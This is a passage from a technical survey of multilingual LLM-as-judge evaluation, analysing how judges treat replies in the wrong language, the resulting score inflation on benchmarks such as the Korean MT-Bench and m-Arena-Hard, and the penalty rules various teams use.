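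*Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* crossed six question languages with six requested answer languages. Only 61.4% of the replies in a human-checked sample were in the requested language. The judge, which was told to consider only correctness, agreed with people on 81.5% of those replies, 74.3% of replies in the wrong language and 70.2% of mixed-language replies. A judge told to ignore everything but correctness may still be less accurate when replies switch language, but the groups may also differ in difficulty, so language isn't necessarily the cause.

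The same study also changed the language of the instruction that asked a model whether its own answer was correct. In one case, a model was almost certain that a correct French answer was right when the instruction was in English or French, but almost certain that the same answer was wrong when the instruction was in Chinese or Hindi. This is an extreme example from a test of confidence, but it shows why a test of judges should report the language of the judge prompt as well as the languages of the question and answer.

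### Why the results differ

The main tests differ in several ways at once.

| Test | Language of the question | What the judge sees | Judge prompt on language |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fairness or Fluency?* | English or the other language | A right and a wrong exam answer, one of them in English | Do not consider it |
| Yin, translated pairs | Same as both answers | A better and a worse answer | Do not favor one unless relevant |
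| Yin, tie tests | Not stated | An English answer and its Chinese translation | Do not favor one unless relevant |
| Zhou and colleagues | Same as the answer | One answer, the worse of a pair | Not mentioned |

The choice of judge matters, since Aya Expanse and M-Prometheus went in opposite directions on the same questions. But it can't explain all the disagreement, because each judge did the reverse in the study by Zhou and colleagues. Averaged over the four types of task in that study, Aya Expanse gave English the lowest score of the 23 languages, although it had leaned toward English when choosing between two answers. M-Prometheus gave English the fourth-highest score, although it had leaned toward the question's language in direct comparisons. A judge's scores for answers in the question's language are therefore a poor guide to how it will treat an answer that switches language.

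The type of task probably matters too. Exam options are short and one of them is wrong, so a competent judge can usually decide on content alone. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, when the question and both answers shared a language, the accuracy gap between English and other languages was smallest in subjects like math and engineering and largest in ones like psychology and business. If judges' language preferences follow the same pattern, they would affect Arena-Hard's technical prompts less than MT-Bench's writing and roleplay questions.

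The closest match to m-Arena-Hard is the part of *Fairness or Fluency?* in which the judge sees a non-English question and chooses between an answer in the same language and one in English. It suggests that the outcome depends heavily on the judge, so a result for one judge shouldn't be applied to another. The match is loose, because the judges saw exam answers instead of long replies and were told to ignore language.

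None of these studies closely matches MT-Bench's pointwise scoring. A suitable test would have the judge score a Korean answer and its English translation separately, with the same Korean question and the public judge prompt both times. The difference between the two scores would be the judge's language penalty.

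## How an unpenalized switch raises a score

Score inflation is the gap between a model's reported score and the score the same replies would get under a stated language penalty. On a benchmark that averages pointwise scores, it follows from a little arithmetic. Let p be the share of wrong-language replies and t the mean score of all the other replies. Let w be the mean score the judge gives the wrong-language replies, and v the mean score they would get under the penalty. Then:

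Reported score = (1 − p)t + pw

Score under the penalty = (1 − p)t + pv

Inflation = p(w − v)

The terms with t cancel, so the quality of a model's replies in the expected language does not affect its inflation. The value of v depends on the purpose of the test. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* tells its judge to accept a correct answer in any language, which makes v equal to w and the inflation zero, even if every reply is in English. A benchmark meant to measure how well a chatbot serves Korean speakers needs a much lower v.

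### An invented example

Suppose model A replies in English to 40% of the prompts on a Korean benchmark and in Korean to the rest. The judge gives its Korean replies an average of 6 out of 10 and its English replies an average of 8. Model B always replies in Korean and scores 6.5.

A's reported score = 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 8 = 6.8

A is therefore ahead of B. If a rule gives every wrong-language reply a 1, the lowest score on the MT-Bench scale, A's score falls to 4.0 and B is well ahead. Without the rule, A's score is inflated by 0.4 × (8 − 1) = 2.8 points.

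A much milder penalty would also change the order. A leads by 0.3 points and 40% of its replies are in English, so the two models draw level if each English reply loses 0.75 points. But if the judge takes off only half a point, A still wins, 6.6 to 6.5. A judge can therefore penalize wrong-language replies and still rank the models incorrectly.

Inflation also differs from the gain from switching. Suppose A's Korean answers to those same prompts would have scored 6. A would have averaged 6.0 without switching, so switching raised its average by 0.8 points. In general, the gain is p(w − u), where u is the score the model would have got for answering the same prompts in the expected language.

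The 4.0 is the relevant score for someone choosing a chatbot for Korean users, because it measures the replies those users would get. A developer who can fix the problem by naming the language in the prompt may care more about the 6.0. Although t is easy to calculate, it can be a misleading estimate of u. Shafique and Marchisio found that some reasoning models switch more often on harder problems, and their answers to those problems might have scored below t in any language.

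### Win rates and the opponent's language

The same arithmetic applies to pairwise judging. Suppose A wins 40% of comparisons when it answers in Korean and 60% when it answers in English. If 40% of its replies are in English, its win rate is 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 60% = 48%. If wrong-language replies always lose, its win rate is 24%.

The second figure assumes that the baseline model always answers in Korean. If the baseline sometimes switches too, the same rule should make its English replies lose to A's Korean ones. Let q be the share of prompts on which the baseline switches, and a the share of comparisons A wins when both models answer in Korean. If the two models switch independently, and two English replies count as a tie worth half a win, then:

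Win rate under the penalty = (1 − p)(1 − q)a + (1 − p)q + pq/2

The table applies this to model A, with p and a both at 0.4. The last row drops the assumption of independence.

| Baseline's wrong-language replies | A's win rate under the penalty |
|---|---|
| None | 24% |
| 20% of prompts | 35% |
| 50% of prompts | 52% |
| The same 40% of prompts as A | 44% |

When the baseline switches languages on half the prompts, the penalty raises A's win rate above the reported 48%, because a judge that ignored language had given the baseline even more undeserved credit than A. When both models switch on the same prompts, perhaps because those are the hardest, the penalty has little effect on the win rate.

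A strong recent baseline such as Gemini 2.5 Flash probably switches languages rarely, so the first row is the best guide to results against it. The other rows matter more for direct comparisons between two open models, either of which may switch often.

### LLaMA 2 70B on the Korean MT-Bench

LLaMA 2 70B scored 58.3 out of 100 on NAVER Cloud's Korean questions with about 98% of its replies in English. MT-Bench scores start at 1, which is 10 on NAVER Cloud's scale. Suppose every English reply had received that minimum and every Korean reply full marks:

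0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 100 = 11.8

Under this rule LLaMA 2 70B could have scored at most 11.8, so the inflation is at least 46.5 points. NAVER Cloud describes the original scale as running from 0 to 10, but the weakest model in its results, Falcon 7B, scored 10.00. This suggests that the judge's minimum was 1. If the minimum were 0, LLaMA 2 70B could have scored at most 2.

This limit depends on three assumptions. One is the 98% figure, which is approximate, but a small error hardly matters. If the true figure were 95%, the limit would be 14.5.

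Another assumption is that no question allows an English answer. Math and coding make up a quarter of MT-Bench, and correct replies to these questions may contain little ordinary language. Even if every math and coding reply had earned full marks in English, the model could have scored at most 34.3, still below the Korean model KORani's 36.9.

The choice of penalty matters most. NAVER Cloud told the judge to deduct points rather than give the minimum score. Deducting two points out of ten from every English reply would lower the score of 58.3 by at most 19.6, to 38.7, and LLaMA 2 70B would stay just ahead of KORani. The judge may already have deducted some points, in which case the 58.3 includes part of the penalty.

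None of this shows the model's true rank. NAVER Cloud notes that most of the open models had trouble answering in Korean, so a consistent penalty would probably lower several other scores too.

### When the effect is large

Switching inflates a model's score by a large amount when the model switches often and the judge rates the switched replies highly. The model also gains if its English answers are better than the ones it would have written in the expected language. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured something close to this difference in quality for Llama 3 8B in *Language Imbalance Driven Rewarding for Multilingual Self-Improving*.

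The researchers gave Llama 100 prompts in each of seven languages and had GPT-4 score the replies from 0 to 10. The judge prompt named the expected language and listed it as the first criterion. They then had Llama translate its own English answers into the other six languages, and GPT-4 scored the translations. As a check, GPT-4o scored the original replies again.

| Language of the prompt | Original replies, GPT-4 | Original replies, GPT-4o | Translated English answers, GPT-4 |
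|---|---|---|---|
| English | 9.60 | 9.68 | – |
| Spanish | 8.34 | 8.99 | 9.32 |
| Italian | 6.66 | 7.65 | 8.72 |
| French | 6.43 | 7.64 | 9.17 |
| German | 4.69 | 6.40 | 8.96 |
| Russian | 2.21 | 4.51 | 7.75 |
| Japanese | 0.76 | 2.97 | 7.89 |

The translated answers did better in every language, even though translation usually loses something. The gap was about one point in Spanish and seven in Japanese, but much of the Japanese gap isn't a difference in quality. Yang and colleagues note that the model often replied in the wrong language to Japanese and Russian prompts, and the judge had instructions to mark such replies down.

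The Japanese result is therefore also evidence that GPT-4 can penalize wrong-language replies severely. If nearly all the replies to the Japanese prompts were in English and were as good as the model's answers to the English prompts, a judge that ignored language would have given them about 9.6 instead of 0.76.

Using the same criteria, GPT-4o scored the same Japanese replies 2.2 points higher than GPT-4 did, and the same Russian replies 2.3 points higher. In English the two judges differed by less than 0.1. GPT-4o may have been more lenient toward wrong-language replies or toward weak replies in general, but the English scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish these explanations.

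A judge that is strict when scoring replies one at a time may also be more lenient when comparing two directly. GPT-4 preferred the translated Japanese answers to the original replies in 79% of pairs. Since the translations averaged 7.89 and the originals 0.76 when scored separately, one might expect the translations to win almost every time. Some of the other 21% may have been ties.

Yang and colleagues also ran a multilingual version of AlpacaEval, a pairwise benchmark, and told the judge that a good reply should be in the language of the prompt. Against GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 70B won 39.7% of comparisons in English, 32.6% in Spanish and only 9.5% in German. Marchisio and colleagues had found that the same model failed to keep to German on 69% of their German prompts. If the same share of the German AlpacaEval replies had this fault and always lost, and the other 31% won as often as the Spanish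 replies, the win rate would be 0.31 × 32.6% = 10.1%, close to the actual 9.5%.

If the judge had ignored the language of the replies, Llama 3 70B's English replies to German prompts might have won as often as its replies to English prompts. Its German win rate would then have been about 37.5%, 27 points higher than under the penalty. That would have moved it from well below Qwen2 72B, which won 23.9% in German, to well above it. This rough estimate combines two different sets of prompts, but it shows that a reversal like the one in the invented example is plausible with real models.

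### When the effect is negligible

If p is near zero, whether the judge penalizes wrong-language replies has little effect on the score. *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality* (2024) tested versions of Google's PaLM 2, each tuned on a single language and then prompted in others. The team read 240 replies, 20 for each prompt language, and found that 239 were in the same language as the prompt.

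On a scale from 1 to 10, a lenient judge can inflate the score of a wrong-language reply by at most 9 points. With 1 such reply in 240, the average score rises by at most 0.04 points. The true rate could still be about 2% given a sample of that size, which would raise the limit to about 0.2 points.

For models that rarely switch languages, the score gain from unpenalized switches is small next to other sources of error. Yin warns that translating a pair of answers changes verdicts enough to reorder models with close scores. A developer of such a model would gain more from checking the judge's general accuracy in each language than from adding a language penalty.

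A model that switches languages on half the prompts in one of m-Arena-Hard's 23 languages, and never in the other 22, switches on about 2% of prompts overall. A penalty for switching would barely change its total score but could halve its score in that one language.

### The same replies with and without a penalty

The comparison by Chen and colleagues, who changed the score of every wrong-language reply to 0, appears to be the only one published. Leaving aside the English-only models, the tuning method affected which models' scores fell least. With LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights, models tuned on all the languages together lost the least. When the team trained all the weights, models tuned separately for each language lost the least. Larger models weren't always more reliable. When tuned with LoRA, larger versions of BLOOM, an open multilingual model, lost at least as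 much as smaller ones.

These losses overstate how lenient GPT-3.5 was, because the language check sets wrong-language replies to 0, while the lowest score the judge could give was 1. If a model answered all 50 prompts in English and GPT-3.5 gave every reply a 1, the model would still lose 50 points. Setting wrong-language replies to 1 instead would isolate the judge's leniency.

Chen and colleagues report average changes in score, but not how the models ranked before and after the check. No study appears to have published such rankings for a translated MT-Bench or Arena-Hard, so there is no direct evidence of how often an unpenalized switch changes the order of models on either benchmark.

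Other teams applied a penalty and published only the corrected scores. In *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots*, Kew, Schottmann and Sennrich (2023) had GPT-3.5 rate replies from 1 to 6 for helpfulness and gave any wrong-language reply a 1. They tuned Llama 2 7B on 3,200 conversations, either all in English or with 200 in Spanish. The 200 Spanish conversations significantly raised the scores in most of the other languages tested, including many absent from the tuning data.

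Much of this improvement might not have shown up in the scores without the penalty. The English-only model often answered in English, and those answers would have kept whatever scores GPT-3.5 gave them. A judge that ignores the language of a reply can therefore distort a study's conclusions about training as well as a leaderboard.

On the Romanian MT-Bench, Mistral 7B scored 1.04 and Llama 3.1 8B scored 5.69 after Masala and colleagues set the non-Romanian answers to 0. The scores before this correction can be partly reconstructed from the published figures. If GPT-4o had given Mistral's 133 non-Romanian answers an average of 5.6, Mistral would have matched Llama's 5.69. Mistral's Romanian answers averaged about 6, so it may well have been ahead before the correction.

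Adjusting stored scores gives a cleaner comparison than using results from an old and a new judge prompt, such as those of Raju and colleagues. Any new instruction can also change verdicts on replies in the right language, and a judge's verdicts vary between runs.

### When the judge selects training data

Developers also use judges and reward models to choose the replies they train new models on. They often have a model write several replies to a prompt, then keep the one with the highest score. This can make occasional language switches frequent.

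Suppose a model writes four replies to each Korean prompt, and each reply has a 20% chance of being in English. If the reward model always scores English replies higher, it selects one for every prompt that has at least one English reply, which is 1 − 0.8⁴ = 59% of prompts. If language doesn't affect its scores and the replies are equally good, 20% of the selected replies are in English. If it always scores Korean replies higher, it selects English only when all four replies are in English, which is 0.2⁴, or about 0.2% of prompts. When the English replies are better, they make up more than 20% of the selected replies even if language doesn't affect the scores.

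Some reward models do lean toward English. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) used 100 questions per language about cultural common sense. The team kept each prompt in its original language and had reward models score translations of the response into ten languages. Two of the models showed a bias toward English. The team also converted the difference Δ between the score for a translation and the score for the response in the prompt's language into a consistency score:

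Consistency = e^(−k|Δ|)

Here k controls how fast the score drops as the difference grows. The better reward models were generally more consistent, but a perfectly consistent one would give a wrong-language reply full credit. The formula also ignores the sign of Δ, so a model that penalizes the wrong language can get the same consistency score as one that rewards it.

Standard tests of reward models don't reveal this problem. *CroCo* (2026), a study of multilingual preference training, checked its reward model and judges on m-RewardBench, which translates the prompt and both replies into the same language. A model can therefore do well on that test without being tested on a reply in the wrong language.

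The same study comes closest to testing what happens when the selected replies are in the wrong language. Preference training uses pairs of replies to make a model more likely to write the chosen one and less likely to write the rejected one. The study used three versions of its training data for EuroLLM-9B, an open European model. In the first, the prompt was in the language of the chosen reply. In the second, the prompt was in the language of the rejected reply, and the chosen reply was in a different language. In the third, the prompt's language was assigned at random from seven.

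The second version resembles the data a judge would produce if it always preferred a good wrong-language reply to a weaker one in the expected language. The team concluded that the prompt should match the chosen reply. But a real judge would produce such pairs only some of the time, and the experiment doesn't show how many it takes to do harm.

Yang and colleagues did roughly the opposite. For each non-English prompt, they translated the model's English answer into the prompt's language and used it as the chosen reply, with the model's original answer as the rejected one. When the original answer was in English, training on the pair taught the model not to switch to English.

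After two rounds of this training, Llama 3 8B's score on a multilingual MT-Bench rose from 5.86 to 7.37 in Russian and from 6.36 to 7.62 in German, while its English score rose only from 8.20 to 8.30. In a separate experiment on math problems, similar training cut the share of wrong-language answers in Russian from 7.6% to 0.4%. Not all the improvement on MT-Bench came from using the right language, since the translated answers were probably better in content too. The translation step was still essential, because if the chosen replies had stayed in English, the same pairs could have taught the model to answer Russian users in English.

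Language confusion after preference training may come from the training itself rather than from bad data selected by the judge. In experiments by Marchisio and colleagues, word-level pass rates fell after preference training, most sharply when both the instruction data and the preference data were in English. They hypothesize that the training makes common English words less likely, which leaves rare words from other languages relatively more likely. To separate the two causes, researchers would need to train the same model on data selected with and without a language penalty. No published study appears to have done this.

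## Scoring rules that take language into account

A rule that lowers the score of a wrong-language reply has to detect the language and set the size of the deduction. Some teams instruct the judge to do both in its prompt. Others detect the language with software, then either set the score to zero or reduce it with a formula. These rules differ most on replies that are only partly in the wrong language or contain hardly any ordinary language.

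### Instructions to the judge

In 2024, Devine added one sentence to the MT-Bench judge prompt to stop the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, from accepting factually correct English answers to questions in other languages. The sentence told the judge to consider "whether the prompt responded in the correct language" ("prompt" is presumably a slip for "model") and how fluent and natural the response was.

The sentence makes language one criterion among several but doesn't set a deduction for the wrong language. A judge could take off half a point or eight points for an English reply and still follow the instruction. Devine's results don't show which GPT-4 Turbo was closer to. Llama 3 is the obvious test case, because the paper describes it as often replying in English to prompts in other languages, but the paper gives the original Llama 3 8B Instruct a score only on the English questions.

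Imajo, Hirano and colleagues (2025), in *A Judge-free LLM Open-ended Generation Benchmark Based on the Distributional Hypothesis*, used a stricter prompt to have GPT-4o score answers to 50 short questions based on Japan's national curriculum guidelines. Scores ranged from 1 to 10. Under this prompt, a reply in a language other than Japanese loses points unless the question requires that language, and a reply with no Japanese at all gets the lowest score. Replies that consist only of Python scripts or calculation results are exempt.

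Under this rule, a reply with no Japanese gets the lowest score, while an English answer that opens with a Japanese greeting loses an unspecified number of points. Some models wrote similar replies on the Romanian MT-Bench.

A third prompt sets a fixed score for wrong-language replies. It comes from *Task-Preserving Multilingual Instruction Tuning for Open-Ended QA in WMT 2026 MIST* (Sant, Luque and Escolano, 2026), a paper by a team in a shared task on following instructions in many languages. The team's judge, Gemma 4 31B, scored replies from 1 to 5. A reply "written mainly in the wrong language" gets a 2, the same score as one that is mostly wrong or incomplete, and only replies in the correct language can get a 4 or 5. The prompt defines the correct language as the one the user requests or, if the user doesn't request one, the language the user writes in.

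The fixed score makes the penalty predictable, but readers can't tell from the score alone why an answer got a low mark. An excellent English answer to a Finnish question and a mostly wrong answer in Finnish both get a 2. After extra training, the average score of the team's model in Finnish rose from 2.65 to 2.90. These averages don't show whether the model's Finnish got better or it just used Finnish more often.

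Evidence is mixed on whether judges follow instructions to consider a reply's language. GPT-4o ignored such an instruction on the Romanian MT-Bench, but GPT-4 scored replies to Japanese prompts harshly when Yang and colleagues made language the first criterion. The effect of the instructions that NAVER Cloud and SambaNova added is unknown.

Judges sometimes ignore even very specific rules. *KOFFVQA*, a Korean benchmark of questions about images, reviewed 28 cases in which GPT-4o or Gemini 2.0 Flash had scored a reply incorrectly. In 12 of them, the judge had followed its own interpretation instead of a written grading criterion. Those criteria were about content, but a judge could ignore an instruction about language in the same way.

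### Judge prompts for translated benchmarks

Dang et al. and Lushtaku et al. used different judge prompts for m-Arena-Hard, so readers need to look up the prompt behind each win rate to know which language rule, if any, the judge was given. JudgeArena, the software from Lushtaku et al., stores a digital fingerprint of the judge prompt with every run, so anyone comparing two runs can at least see whether the wording changed.

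Lushtaku and colleagues translated their judge prompt into Arabic, Chinese, Polish and Ukrainian, then had the same judge reassess the same replies from eight open models. None of the 32 win rates changed by more than 0.02. Translating the prompt probably doesn't make a judge much stricter about the language of replies, so it is unlikely to replace an explicit language rule, although this test would show little if the models rarely switched languages.

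Other multilingual judge prompts don't specify whether a reply in the wrong language should lose points. *Is It Good Data for Multilingual Instruction Tuning* (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo and Command R+ score replies from 1 to 5 on the same six qualities as MT-Bench, with no mention of language. The prompt in *When Languages Disagree* (2026) names the language of the questions but limits the judge to correctness and helpfulness. A judge could infer that a helpful answer to a Korean question should be in Korean, but the prompt doesn't require it to.

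### Setting the score to zero

*KOFFVQA* uses a program called langid, rather than the judge, to check the language of each reply. The judge scores the reply from 0 to 10 against criteria written for that question, but the score becomes zero if langid finds that the reply isn't in Korean. Replies made up entirely of numbers and special characters are exempt, since "3" can be a correct answer in any language. The team justifies the rule by arguing that a model that answers a Korean question in another language, without being told to, isn't performing the intended task.

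This penalty is the same for every model and every judge. If the team keeps the judge's original scores, anyone can recalculate the results under a different rule without running the judge again.

Because of the check, English replies score badly on *KOFFVQA* however the judge, Gemma 2 9B, grades them, so their low scores aren't evidence that it took their language into account. The judge's 89.3% accuracy doesn't test this either, because the team left non-Korean replies out of the sample used to measure it.

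The main weakness is that langid gives the whole reply a single label. A reply might keep all its points if it is slightly more than half Korean and lose them all if it is slightly less. The exemption is also narrow. It covers "3" but not "3 cm," a web address or a brand name in Latin letters, any of which could be the right answer to a question about a photograph.

### Taking the square root

KoMT-Bench, a Korean version of MT-Bench from LG AI Research, has a milder penalty. If a reply isn't in Korean, its score is replaced by the square root of that score:

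Score under the penalty = √(judge's score)

A 9 becomes 3, a 4 becomes 2, and a 1 stays at 1, so better replies lose more points. On MT-Bench's scale from 1 to 10, a wrong-language reply can score at most about 3.2.

Taking the square root of a wrong-language reply's score, rather than setting it to zero, keeps these replies ranked by quality. A model that understands Korean questions and answers them well in English will score higher than one that misunderstands them and answers badly in English. This helps developers, because the first model may need only a little training to reply in Korean.

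The penalty is still large enough to change rankings. On NAVER Cloud's Korean MT-Bench, taking the square root of the original scores for LLaMA 2 70B's English replies would have lowered its total from 58.3 to at most 25.5. KORani, which scored 36.9, would have overtaken it, provided KORani answered in Korean.

The size of the deduction is arbitrary, however, as there is no obvious reason why an English answer worth 9 should get 3 instead of 2 or 5. The effect also depends on the scale. On a scale from 0 to 100, a 90 would drop to 9.5, which is far harsher, while on a scale from 0 to 1, a 0.9 would rise to 0.95. A team that borrows the rule has to apply it to scores from 1 to 10 before any conversion.

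A milder penalty does less damage when the software misidentifies the language. Suppose a model's Korean replies all score 8 and the software wrongly flags 2% of them. Setting those scores to zero lowers the model's average by 0.16 points, while replacing them with their square roots lowers it by 0.10. If the software wrongly flags 20% of the replies, which could happen on a technical benchmark full of code, the average falls by 1.6 points with zeros and 1.0 with square roots.

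### Five replies to one Korean prompt

Suppose a user asks in Korean for a Python function that removes duplicates from a list without changing the order. Five replies contain the same correct function. Four add an explanation: one in Korean, one in English, one in Korean with a final paragraph in English, and one in Korean with a stray Chinese word. The fifth is just the function, with no comments.

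A judge that ignored language might give all five replies a 9 out of 10, or 5 out of 5 on Sant and colleagues' scale. The table shows the scores that each rule implies, with "Japanese" changed to "Korean" in Imajo and colleagues' prompt. The first three rules depend on the judge, so their scores are interpretations of the wording, not measured results. The last two columns assume that the software gives each reply one language label and labels the all-Korean reply as Korean even though it contains code. The KoMT-Bench column also assumes that there is no exemption for code.

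| Reply | Devine | Imajo and colleagues | Sant and colleagues (out of 5) | *KOFFVQA* | KoMT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Korean | 9 | 9 | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| All English | Below 9 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Korean with an English paragraph | 9 or lower | 9 or lower | 3 or 4 | 9 or 0 | 9 or 3 |
| Korean with one Chinese word | 9 or slightly lower | 9 or slightly lower | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| Code only | Unclear | 9 | Unclear | 0 | 3 |

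Devine's sentence may be far too lenient for the all-English reply, since a judge could follow it and still give an 8. But a zero or a 1 seems too harsh, because Korean programmers can copy the function and run it even if they can't read the explanation. An English answer about how to remove limescale from a kettle would be worthless to someone who reads no English, and even a 3 would be generous. None of these rules adjusts the penalty to how much the user needs to understand the text.

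The reply with an English paragraph exposes the weakness of a single label. With KOFFVQA's rule, the paragraph costs either nothing or everything, depending on how long it is. Checking each line would catch the paragraph every time, but giving the whole reply a zero for it would be excessive. A team could instead scale the score by the share of the explanation that is in Korean:

Score under the penalty = 1 + (judge's score − 1) × share in Korean

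If three-quarters of the explanation is in Korean, a score of 9 drops to 7. Sant and colleagues' prompt could lower scores in a similar way because it tells the judge to penalize unnecessary language mixing, but it relies on the judge to notice the mixing.

Both software rules ignore the stray Chinese word. That is slightly lenient, but most readers would still understand the reply. Searching for Chinese characters would find the word but also flag legitimate uses, since Korean writers sometimes put Chinese characters in brackets to clarify a term. A judge can tell these cases apart in principle, but GPT-4o often failed to prefer the clean reply in MM-Eval's tests with inserted foreign words.

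Only the prompt by Imajo and colleagues clearly handles code-only replies well. Python keywords contain letters, so KOFFVQA's exemption doesn't cover them, and a correct code-only reply gets a zero. Removing code before the language check, and skipping the check if nothing is left, would solve this. Skipping the check shouldn't excuse a missing explanation if the user asked for one, but the judge can mark that down as incomplete.

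### Penalties in pairwise judging

Setting a score to zero or taking its square root only works if the judge gives a numeric score, and Arena-Hard's judge gives only a verdict on which reply is better. A team can still run a language check and override the verdict, so that a Korean reply to a Korean prompt always beats an English one. If both replies are in the wrong language, the team can call a tie or let the verdict stand.

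JudgeArena's default judge gives scores, which the program converts into a probability of winning, so a team could penalize wrong-language replies before the conversion. Suppose two replies each score 9, but reply B is wrongly in English. Taking the square root of B's score lowers its probability of winning from 0.50 to 0.14, and setting the score to zero lowers it to 0.06.

B can still win even if its score is set to zero. If the Korean reply scores only 3, B's probability of winning is 0.29 with a zero and 0.50 with the square root. To make wrong-language replies always lose, a team has to set their probability of winning to 0 directly.

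### Reporting language and quality separately

A team can avoid choosing a penalty by publishing the judge's score beside the line-level pass rate (LPR), the share of replies with every line in the expected language. Readers can then decide how much language matters to them. A company whose staff all read English may accept a lower LPR than a public health service would. The report on the Polish model Bielik similarly lists the share of replies in Polish.

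An average score and an LPR aren't enough to work out a penalized score. Suppose a model has an average score of 6.8 on a Korean benchmark and an LPR of 60%. If its Korean replies average 6 and the others 8, setting the others to zero gives 3.6. If its Korean replies average 8 and the others 5, the overall average is still 6.8, but the penalized score is 4.8. To let readers apply their own penalty, the team has to publish separate averages for replies that pass and fail the language check.

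The share of replies mainly in the wrong language is also useful, because it separates models that routinely fail to reply in the user's language from those that fail only occasionally.

Reporting only the average for replies in the expected language can badly mislead readers about a model's quality in Korean if the model switches languages on harder prompts. Shafique and Marchisio found that some reasoning models do this in mathematics.

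Suppose a benchmark has 50 easy prompts and 50 hard ones. Model A always replies in Korean and averages 8 on the easy prompts and 4 on the hard ones, for an overall average of 6. Model B writes equally good Korean answers to the easy prompts but answers all the hard ones in English. If only Korean replies count toward the average, B scores 8 and appears two points better than A because its answers to the hard prompts are excluded.

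Comparing the models only on prompts that both answered in Korean removes this advantage. Both models then score 8, but the comparison no longer covers the hard prompts. Publishing B's LPR of 50% beside its average at least lets readers see that the average leaves out half the benchmark.

Discarding wrong-language replies can also lower a model's score. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* compared ten models' accuracy on all replies with their accuracy on replies in the requested language.

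| Test | Replies in the requested language | Accuracy, all replies | Accuracy, those replies only |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSQA (questions tied to particular languages and cultures) | 74.1% | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| MMMLU (translated exam questions) | 63.2% | 52.3% | 50.2% |
| TriviaQA (general trivia) | 51.9% | 31.6% | 29.7% |

The changes are small, but the filter removed nearly half of the TriviaQA replies. Many of these were probably acceptable, because trivia answers are often names or numbers that don't clearly belong to any language. The paper cautions that whether a reply is in the requested language depends on the model and the language, so the filtered figures describe a selected group of replies.

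The labels were fairly reliable. Software counted a reply as being in the requested language if at least 75% of its identifiable letters were in that language. The software and human reviewers agreed on whether a reply was in the requested language for 85.6% of 972 replies. But the software rarely detected mixed-language replies, which reviewers found in 9.5% of the sample.

### When the judge should ignore language

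Some evaluations measure only whether an answer is correct. In *Gained in Translation* (2026), a study of judges for multilingual reasoning, the judge receives two replies and a correct solution in English. The prompt states that the replies may be in various languages, and the judge chooses the one closer in meaning to the solution. The rubric in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* explicitly rules out any penalty for the language of the answer or for spelling a name in another script.

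There is a good case for scoring truth regardless of language. A model that answers a Hindi question about the capital of Australia with "Canberra," in Latin letters, knows the answer. Giving it a 2 out of 5 would understate its knowledge and make models that follow language requests seem to know more than they do. The second study tests whether models can tell if their own answers are true, so it needs labels that depend only on truth.

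This argument doesn't apply to benchmarks of how well a chatbot serves Korean speakers. Language can also distort the results of a study that measures only correctness, because a model may raise its accuracy by switching to a language it handles better.

In the confidence study, for example, when the researchers requested TriviaQA answers in a language other than English, accuracy was 11.7 percentage points higher for questions in English than for questions in other languages. Among replies in the requested language, it was only 8.1 points higher. The researchers concluded that part of the benefit of asking in English came from models answering in English despite the request. They could tell because they had recorded the language of each reply separately from its correctness.

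The judge prompt in *Gained in Translation* does not instruct the judge to give such a label. If a developer used the judge's verdicts to train a model, an English reply could beat a slightly less accurate one in the user's language. The developer would need a separate reward or check for language to discourage the model from switching to English.

### Whether any rule improves agreement with people

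There is no direct evidence that any of these rules brings scores closer to human raters' scores. Devine's paper doesn't compare results with and without the added sentence. Sant and colleagues state that they didn't check their judge against human annotations or a second judge. KOFFVQA's comparison with human scores leaves out the replies that its language rule affects.

Imajo and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 across 50 models between the GPT-4o judge's scores and their own automatic score. The automatic score mainly measures how many short sequences of characters a reply shares with 1,000 Japanese reference answers to the same question. An English reply would share almost none and score close to zero, so high marks from the judge for English replies would have weakened the correlation. But every model saw 20 sample answers in Japanese before each question, so English replies were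 probably rare, and the correlation is weak evidence that the language instruction worked.

Chen and colleagues' human ratings don't settle the matter either, because a rule that sets the scores of wrong-language replies to zero would agree with their raters' instructions by design. A better test would ask Korean speakers to score replies without telling them how to treat language, then compare their scores with those from each rule. The test would need many wrong-language replies, since a handful would barely affect the overall correlation. Researchers should also record how well each rater reads English, because fluent readers may take only one point off an English reply that others would score zero.
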